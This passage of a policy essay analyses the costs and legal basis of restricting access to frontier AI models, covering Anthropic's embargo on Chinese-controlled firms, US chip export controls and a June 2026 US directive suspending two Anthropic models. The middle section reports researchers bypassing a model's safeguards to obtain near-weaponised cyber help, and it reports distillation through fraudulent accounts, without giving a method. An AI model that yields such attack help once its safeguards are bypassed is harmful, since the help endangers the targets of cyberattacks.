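In the earlier example, a developer selling a model openly earned 200 a month for six months, or 1,200, before a copy appeared. Suppose that selling only to vetted customers reduces this to 150 a month but delays the copy for nine months after release. The developer then earns 1,350, which is more than it would from open sale. If the copy appears after seven months, the developer earns only 1,050 and would have done better to sell to everyone. In general, a developer that gives up a share s of its monthly earnings must keep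 earning for 1/(1 − s) times as long to break even. If it gives up a quarter, it needs eight months instead of six.

The evidence that restrictions delay competitors this long is weak. Zhipu took only about five months to match the withheld Mythos Preview at building exploits, which is no longer than the usual lag behind models on general sale. Zhipu might have caught up even faster with open access, but this case shows no sign of a longer earning period. A competitor that relies on its own research will catch up at about the same time whatever the developer's terms of sale.

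According to Leicht, many employees of leading developers think better monitoring and usage rules would deal with distillation. A developer could then keep most of its customers and close only suspicious accounts. Leicht still expects stricter identity checks and more access conditions based on geopolitics, partly because politicians respond to the issue of Chinese firms copying American technology.

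### Anthropic's embargo on Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic voluntarily gave up existing customers on 4 September 2025 by extending its ban on sales to China to Chinese-controlled firms elsewhere. Until then, Chinese companies had used Claude through subsidiaries registered in other countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel these firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff prefer.

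OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* reports that the rule took effect immediately, was the first of its kind from an American AI company, and could affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

The two public figures for the cost both come from Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an executive had estimated the cost to the Financial Times at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive later gave a slightly higher figure, writing that Anthropic had chosen to forgo "several hundred million dollars in revenue" to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The US military was then threatening to drop Anthropic over its limits on surveillance and autonomous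 weapons, and Amodei was citing the lost revenue as proof of the company's loyalty, so he had no reason to understate it.

Neither figure comes with a period or a method. If the loss was $300 million a year, it was about 5% of Anthropic's revenue, which was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If those customers' spending had grown as fast as everyone else's, they would have spent about $900 million in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than the operating loss for the quarter, but serving them would also have cost money, and Anthropic would have had to find even more chips.

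Amodei called such decisions contrary to the company's short-term interest, but they may still serve its long-term interest. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all develop AI models, and Anthropic gave distillation as one of its reasons for the rule. By the formula above, giving up 5% of earnings pays for itself if it extends a six-month earning period by only about ten days. But the embargo was far from complete, since Anthropic says Chinese developers copied Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

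The loss was small enough for a fast-growing company to absorb, so the case shows that a developer may accept a modest loss of revenue for strategic reasons, but not that it would give up half its market. Anthropic treats larger exclusions as a danger to the business. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists lost revenue among the possible results of government action. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that new American rules on China-linked customers could shrink its market further.

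### What the seller's accounts leave out

All these calculations concern the developer's profit, which reflects harm to others only through any damages it has to pay and any customers it loses through bad publicity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". As investors, shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, and everyone else would bear nearly all the remaining losses from such a catastrophe.

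The accounts also leave out most of what customers gain. Customers pay less than a useful service is worth to them, or they wouldn't buy it, and other people may benefit from what they build. Leicht agrees with critics of Anthropic's restrictions that keeping frontier models from start-ups harms innovation and growth, because people find out what AI is good for by trying it. So a restriction may do the public a great deal of harm even if the developer loses little money.

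In the example with 200 units of capacity, the excluded customers would have paid 300 for their 30 units. If serving them costs 120, the developer loses 180 by refusing. If the service was worth 700 to them, they lose the 400 beyond what they would have paid, and the exclusion costs 580 in total. If their use would have done 300 of harm to others, the exclusion is a mistake, even though 300 is more than the developer's loss. If the harm would have been 1,000, the exclusion is right, although a developer that cared only about profit would never choose it.

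A shortage of chips reduces the public cost as well as the private one, because other customers get the 30 units. If those units are worth 600 to them, the exclusion costs society only 100. But if the developer sells to whoever pays most or applied first, the units may go from a start-up with a valuable idea to a bank that would use them to slightly improve its meeting notes.

A government that wants a restriction could pay the developer for its lost sales. In the example with spare capacity, a payment of 180 would remove the developer's financial reason to object. The excluded customers would still be 400 worse off, and if they are foreign, the government has little reason to compensate them.

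## Foreign substitutes and lost markets

The second economic objection to restrictions is that a developer may keep losing sales after a restriction ends. A ban leaves the buyer without a capability in the short run, which is usually the purpose, but excluded customers may respond by switching to a rival's models or investing in a supplier of their own. In the long run, the seller may therefore face a new competitor. Customers may also distrust the seller even after it lets them back in.

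Suppose a ban is worth 30 a year to the seller's country until the excluded buyer builds a substitute, which takes three years. The new supplier then takes sales worth 15 a year from the seller. The country gains 90 in the first three years and loses all of it over the next six. But if the buyer would have finished a substitute after seven years even without the ban, the ban only makes the competitor arrive four years earlier. The country then loses 60 because of the ban and ends up 30 ahead.

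A ban can also lead other countries to invest in substitutes after it has ended. Suppose a country's firms gain 100 a year from an American model. For 6 a year, the country could keep open-weights models ready on its own computers, which would preserve 60 of the 100 in a year when it lost access. The fallback is worth buying if the chance of losing access is above 10% a year, so a government that put the chance at 5% wouldn't buy it. If a sudden shutdown, like that of Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, raises the government's estimate to 15%, it will pay for the fallback and may keep paying long after access returns. Firms may then move routine work to those computers too, which reduces the American developer's sales.

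### The case for selling widely

In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), Jamison argues that the United States has led in technology by making its software and cloud services indispensable abroad. More users give an AI developer more feedback, and other companies build expertise and products around its models. Blocking legitimate foreign customers sends their business to competitors, who tend to stay once established. Jamison would still deny access to adversarial governments and for uses with clear military applications.

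Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say it was no coincidence that three foreign models were released or promoted after the June shutdown. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. The shutdown may have affected the advertising and perhaps the release dates, but competitive models take longer than a few days to build, so it can't explain why these models existed.

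They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weights models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Nearly all of that growth must have come before the shutdown, because their article appeared on 1 July. Price is a more likely cause. Gordon (2026) reported in Fortune that a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5. If all the Chinese usage had sold at DeepSeek's price and all the rest at Anthropic's, Chinese models would have earned only about a tenth of the revenue.

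Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, made a more cautious forecast in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Khan expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weights models "at least on the margin".

The harder it is for customers to change models, the more a seller can gain from wide sales and lose from a ban. When switching takes a year of rewriting software and retraining staff, wide sales tie customers to the seller, and a ban can lose them for good. Wide sales create little loyalty among customers who can switch in an afternoon, but those lost to a ban can also come back easily.

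### Dependence and the power to withhold

Selling widely gives a country influence over its customers only if it can later threaten to stop supplying them. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) makes this argument about hardware. A country that buys 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei must also use Huawei's software, but AI chips can run any developer's models, and the seller has no control over them after the sale. Of 103 models that Chinese developers made in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware. The article recommends renting out chips in American data centres instead, where the provider can vet customers and end their access.

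Hosted models already work this way, and they have brought some influence. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for a close partnership on AI. But the power to withhold access also worries customers, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that coercion "invites exit". In the example above, losing access costs a country 100 a year before it has a fallback and only 40 afterwards, so a supplier that carries out its threat once has a weaker threat the next time.

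A government that wants lasting influence over friendly countries should therefore sell them hosted access and almost never cut it off. This policy is compatible with most of Jamison's recommendations and with refusing to sell chips to China.

### What chip controls cost American firms

The closest modern evidence comes from semiconductors. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024.

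Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, matched the controls against monthly trade figures. American chip exports fell significantly, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose significantly. These competitors probably met some of the demand that American firms could no longer serve.

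The evidence on revenue is mixed. *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, summarises a New York Federal Reserve study by Crosignani, Silva and colleagues, which found that affected American firms lost revenue, profits, bank credit and jobs after the October 2022 announcement and didn't form new relationships to replace their Chinese customers. CEPA, a think tank, cites the same research for a $130 billion loss in market value. By contrast, *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that American equipment makers replaced their lost Chinese business within a few quarters. The two findings cover different groups of firms, and the equipment makers were selling during a worldwide boom.

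Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, also had other buyers. Abiri cites an estimate that restrictions would reduce its sales by $8 billion in one quarter. Yet Nvidia's market value reached a record $5 trillion in October 2025. The restrictions may have cost the company a great deal, but they didn't stop it from growing.

A more serious worry is that lower sales will leave less money for the research that maintains the lead a country is trying to protect. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) uses an economic model to show how this could happen if American chipmakers lost access to Chinese commercial markets, but researchers have not observed that scenario. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation* (2024) looked at thirty firms and found no harm to innovation. Two years is a short time in chip research, so the study can't rule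 out slower effects.

### What chip controls did to China

The controls have kept China short of advanced chips. ICLE cites the analyst Gregory Allen, who found that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had planned to make hundreds of thousands of advanced wafers a month but was limited to the low tens of thousands. (Wafers are silicon discs that are cut into chips.) Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips and the American figure at 6.89 million, at least 43 times as many.

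CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports a forecast that Chinese suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Because controls limit the number of imported chips, that share can rise quickly while the total supply remains far below what Chinese developers want. The share alone is therefore weak evidence of the new competitor that critics predicted.

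The controls also made Chinese engineers use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek trained on the H800, a chip whose communication with other chips Nvidia had slowed to comply with the rules. According to ICLE, DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage this communication. The link to the controls is unusually direct, because they created the limit that the engineers were working around.

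It is harder to establish the broader claim that the controls pushed China towards open, efficient AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measures how often developers copied language-model projects on the software site GitHub to modify them. Around major American policy events, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing. These findings fit the claim, but Jin and colleagues report only an association. China was already promoting open-source software before the controls, and its developers may have had other reasons to release and copy models at those times.

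Studies disagree about how controls affect innovation. CEPA cites research finding that controls from 2007 to 2019 led Chinese technology firms to produce more high-quality innovations. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40% in restricted fields, relative to unaffected ones. It suggests that the shrinking American market may also have given Chinese firms less reason to innovate.

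Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls narrowed the gap between Chinese and American AI by forcing China to build cheap, self-sufficient alternatives. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because almost all the Chinese models of 2024 were built with American chips. That could be changing, as Jamison mentions a strong Chinese model from June 2026 whose developer reportedly used Chinese-made chips. But the smaller gap doesn't show that the controls failed, since it might have narrowed even faster without them.

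China might have pursued its own chips even without export controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against judging controls by anecdote and discusses solar panels and electric cars, industries in which China became a leader without such controls. China's five-year plans had made technological self-reliance a priority before the 2022 controls. After Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it, even though it was better than what they could get at home. A critic could say that Beijing had learned from the controls not to rely on American chips. Both explanations are plausible, and neither suggests that lifting the controls would bring back the old market.

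### American firms that use Chinese models

American companies also use Chinese models, although no ban stops them from buying American ones. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China published the results of an investigation, opened in April, into Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. When the investigation opened, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said that Anysphere had reportedly built one of its own models on open weights from Moonshot.

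The November report found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. It also found that no American open-weights model is competitive at the same price.

This finding suggests that denial of access explains only part of the shift abroad. If companies in San Francisco choose Chinese models for their price, many companies in São Paulo would do so too, with or without a shutdown. But the finding does count against one kind of restriction, keeping weights private. A developer that does this loses customers who want to run and modify a model themselves, and for now the strongest models they can download are Chinese.

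The committee chairmen compare the situation with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying despite a warning from Congress in 2012, because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is imperfect, because replacing an AI model doesn't require removing equipment from masts. But a model can be harder to find, because other companies may have built it into their products under another name, and according to the report, replacing one can take months.

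Depending on Chinese suppliers also carries risks. Some new licences for Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The chairmen want the United States to develop its own open-weights models and to bar Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

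### What small and middle powers can build

Few countries could respond to a ban by building their own frontier developer. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI capacity, uses about 5 megawatts. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American data centre with about 550,000.

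Better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months, so a determined country can always build something like last year's model, but not quickly enough to match this year's. Even national projects often depend on foreign partners. About 70% of those in one index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the cost of more modest kinds of independence.

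| What a country can get | Approximate cost | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Its own data centres to run open-weights or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
| Open-weights models adapted to its languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Needs that large developers neglect |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Judging and using the models it can get |
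| Legal control of its data and the right to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive information |

One recommendation is that countries keep copies of open weights at home, along with enough hardware to run them, because a foreign hosting service can close as suddenly as a developer can withdraw a model. In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weights models, which could have left some countries dependent on American decisions for both their main supply of models and their fallback.

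Leicht doubts that countries can depend on open-weight models for frontier capability, because these models usually lag behind the frontier and China may stop publishing them. He advises middle powers to negotiate long-term imports, and distinguishes three risks of relying on a foreign supplier. The supplier may raise its prices, which a country can counter by keeping its software compatible with several models. It may reduce supply when chips are scarce, which is harder to guard against because a country can't stockpile the work an AI model does. Or it may cut the country off entirely, a risk that would justify some secure domestic capacity for essential government work. Leicht also warns against protecting a weaker national developer by making local firms use its products, because those firms would then have to compete with foreign firms that use better models.

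So in the long term, a ban on a middle power's customers would mainly send money and users to existing Chinese developers, while the excluded country spent more on computers to run those developers' models. The ban is unlikely to create a new frontier competitor.

### When the objection fails

The objection is much weaker if a substitute takes longer to build than the advantage lasts in importance. Chips come closer to meeting this condition than models do. Huawei doesn't plan to have a chip that matches the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest, whereas Zhipu took only about five months to match Mythos Preview, a withheld model, at the single skill of building exploits.

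Scarce inputs can also protect the seller, because a country with money and good engineers still can't build a competitor if it can't get the chips, electricity or machines it needs. In 2025 China wasn't making enough AI chips for its own developers, let alone for export, so a country that couldn't buy American chips had no Chinese supply to turn to.

A ban also loses fewer customers if other suppliers impose the same limits. When they don't, customers can switch to them, as the rise in equipment exports from Europe and Japan shows. If Beijing did restrict its best models, customers excluded by the United States would have fewer alternatives, though they could keep running any weights they had already downloaded.

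Finally, a ban does little to push a rival toward self-sufficiency if it was going to seek it anyway. This is probably largely true of China, but much less so of Brazil or Indonesia, which have no realistic prospect of building everything themselves and would otherwise be likely customers. The objection is therefore weaker against restrictions on China than against restrictions on other countries.

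ICLE shows that the answer depends heavily on forecasts of AI progress. If AI powerful enough to transform economies and armies arrives within two or three years, keeping chips from China limits how much of that AI China can run at the critical time. If it takes ten years or more, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls may mostly have cost American firms revenue and given China a reason to hurry.

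Suppose China could make all the chips it needs in seven years with controls and in twelve without them. If transformative AI arrives in year three, controls keep China short of chips for the next four years. If it arrives in year ten, China already makes all the chips it needs. Without controls, it would have needed American chips for another two years, and the United States could have withheld them when they mattered most.

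Forecasts have moved towards shorter timelines, including that of Lifland and colleagues, who expect AI to overtake human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, Huawei probably won't have enough competitive chips in time, which supports the controls. But the controls also carry a risk, according to ICLE, because China has less to lose from a war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories if it can't buy their chips.

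Even someone who wants a ban on chips has a reason to delay one on hosted models. A chip sold to China today will still be there in year three, so if a government waits to impose controls, its rival keeps the chips it has already bought. A developer can sell hosted access until the critical year and then stop, leaving the customer with only the answers it has received and anything it has distilled from them. However, customers who expect to lose access may start building a fallback before the ban arrives.

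## Export controls on AI models in 2025 and 2026

A government that wants to cut off foreign users of a hosted model needs a law that covers their access. The United States has used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Administration Regulations. BIS first applied these rules to AI models in January 2025, but only to the weights. In June 2026 it went further and required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models.

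### The 2025 rule on weights

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The framework mainly concerned AI chips but also created a control on the weights of some closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that this control covered those whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations. The framework also divided countries into eighteen close allies, those under an American arms embargo, and all others.

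According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), companies could not store controlled weights in embargoed countries and could export them only to organisations headquartered in the favoured group, under strict cybersecurity standards. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes an exception for exports by companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. An American developer could therefore probably have run its model in its own data centre in Brazil, but would have needed a licence to give the weights to a Brazilian company.

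The rule exempted open weights, since a licence is pointless for a file that anyone can download. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had passed the threshold. American controls on a closed model would therefore have ended once any developer, including a Chinese one, published the weights of a more powerful model. The lags measured in 2026 suggest that this would have taken between three and ten months if officials had judged power by benchmark scores.

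This was never tested in practice, because shortly before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, replace it later and not enforce it in the meantime (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). BIS said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). No replacement framework followed. A year later companies were still asking which older chip rules applied, and the law firm Baker McKenzie reports that BIS had to issue guidance in May 2026 to tell them.

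### When using a model counts as exporting it

American export law also applies inside the country. Under its deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident. For example, a laboratory that shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in Boston has exported it to India. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI controls in the Biden administration, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that officials at the time generally exempted emerging technologies from this rule because they worried about its effect on business.

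Export control law fits model weights fairly well, because whoever has the file has the technology. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on weights would still miss the ordinary users of a hosted model, who never receive the weights. It would mostly affect the developer's own foreign researchers, including some the developer might need to repair the model's safeguards.

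BIS had long held that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and a user of a hosted model receives only answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions in which the bureau took this position, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

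The government could reply that access does give away the technology, because users can distill a model from its answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this argument by comparing answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can laboriously work back from object code to the source code that programmers wrote, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distilling a model from its answers should not be enough to treat access as giving away the technology. The comparison is a good one, but Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of such copying, so distillation is more than a theoretical possibility.

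The government could also argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers a model's help with a cyberattack. It would not cover help with harmless tasks, so to ban all foreign use on this ground, the government would have to show that the developer's safeguards can't reliably block the dangerous answers.

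### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. CEPA notes that American and British officials had reviewed Fable before the launch. The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models' risks, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and is its main cloud provider, had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Schneider reports that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the administration on Thursday.

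Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the directive arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. It was an "is-informed" letter, by which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had used them fairly often to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access either model.

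Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The letter cited the bureau's power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation is a poor match for the order, because civilians in countries such as Canada also lost access.

Anthropic shut off both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in America. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that Anthropic can't see the nationality of people who use a model through another company's software. A request from a sales tool in Ohio, for example, may come from a French citizen.

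The account of the government's reasons comes mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as summarised by Rozenshtein. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused.

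Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, that the government had described its evidence only verbally, and that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect. It thought that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent and fair statutory process.

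Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that, in the company's own tests, several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If those results are right, the directive prevented almost no harm, because a foreign attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. The government's worry makes more sense if the bypass was a sign of worse ones to come, since Anthropic itself considered the underlying model too dangerous to sell without safeguards. That risk could justify a short suspension while experts examined the method, but it is a weaker argument for an eighteen-day one.

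Others suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the government reportedly had no plans to control rival models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also publicly celebrated the directive. None of this shows that the security concern was invented, but a published standard would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

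On 14 June, security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, sent the government an open letter asking it to lift the directive. AInauten's *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* gives the number of signatories as 76, and SC Media reported more than 100 two days later. Stamos, who had read an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw "any factual basis for this action", according to O'Brien. The signatories are well placed to judge how serious the bypass was, but Stamos works for an AI security company, which may have its own interest in keeping access to such models.

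On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the directive, arguing in part that the law doesn't treat hosted access as an export. The government began to retreat three days later. In a second letter, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, says the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

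Fable stayed offline, so for a few days the only available version was the one with fewer safeguards. This made some sense because the government knew who the hundred organisations were but very little about Fable's users.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. In the same announcement the company made four commitments:

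- It would give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them.
- It would quickly report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It would set aside staff and computing for joint security research.
- It would work towards a shared, voluntary standard for testing frontier models.

Anthropic did not describe these measures as conditions for lifting the controls, and some of them continued earlier work. Even so, they look like part of a settlement, and they gave the government much of what the June executive order had asked developers to offer voluntarily.

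### The executive order and GPT-5.6

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a review of "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose the first outside users. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

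Those 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so general sales may start considerably later. The model in the earlier example cost 1,000 to train and earned 200 a month until competitors matched it after six months. If the developer limits the model to trusted partners for 30 days after the 30-day government review, and competitors still match it on the same date, general sales last four months and bring in 800. The developer then loses 200, minus whatever the partners paid.

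OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was an early test of the arrangement. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 26 June OpenAI released it to roughly 20 customers. The government approved each customer individually, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). Quartz thinks this went beyond the voluntary order. The order does provide for choosing early partners jointly, so the main differences were that the government had a veto and that nobody else could buy the model in the meantime.

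OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the limits as a short-term step towards general release within weeks and a repeatable process for later models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, criticised officials choosing customers: "No law. No process. No oversight."

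The administration finished its framework for these reviews by the order's deadline of 1 August but would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the framework would exempt open models. In September a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that large companies had read the rules while open-source developers had mostly been left out.

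*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. It was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. As far as is publicly known, this has not changed as of December 2026. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, which seems fair as long as developers remember what happened to Fable.

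Exempting open models is hard to reconcile with the June directive. The government treated a narrow bypass of a hosted model as an emergency, although Anthropic could change the safeguards or switch the model off. Neither is possible once a model's weights are public. McGuire said in June that, if officials were serious about their action against Fable, he couldn't see how they could permit an open model as capable as Mythos. Within months, a Chinese company they could not control released such a model. The best defence of the exemption may be that an American open model would add less danger now that the Chinese one exists.

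### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

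Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

| | US rule on weights, January 2025 | US directive, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Exporting the weights of the largest closed models | Giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Exporting 23 AI technologies, including deploying restricted models abroad |
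| Use over the internet | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Open weights | Exempt | Irrelevant, because both models were closed | Exempt if already public, otherwise simplified licensing |
| Notice | About four months | None | A published draft, with registration in the meantime |

The Chinese draft distinguishes between using a model remotely and installing it abroad, roughly as American law did before June. A customer in Jakarta could keep sending questions to a model in Shanghai, but the developer might need a licence to install a restricted model on servers in Jakarta.

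The provision on open-source exports could matter more to the rest of the world. Even with simplified licensing, Beijing could presumably refuse or delay the publication of new weights. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that it might change its attitude to open models if somebody used one to attack Chinese interests. If Beijing did restrict publication, substitutes for withheld American models would arrive later, which would make American restrictions more effective.

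### Enforcing a ban on use

Switching off a hosted model is easy, and Anthropic did it within hours, but deciding who should lose access is much harder. Nationality is an especially poor criterion because developers don't normally ask for it and spies can lie about it. By Anthropic's account, Chinese developers had already got past its ban, so a passport check might have blocked ordinary users, such as a dentist in Toronto, and missed a foreign intelligence service. The letter of 26 June avoided this problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign staff. That is workable for a hundred companies but not for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

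Advance notice could have let hostile users spend the remaining time collecting answers or attacking targets, but giving none left honest customers with software that stopped in the middle of a task. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no proportionate remedies between these extremes. One was available in this case, though, because Fable already passed suspicious requests to an older model. The government could have asked Anthropic to send that model every request that touched on security until the company had fixed the bypass. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also publish the technical features that worry it, so that developers would know in advance what might trigger a control.

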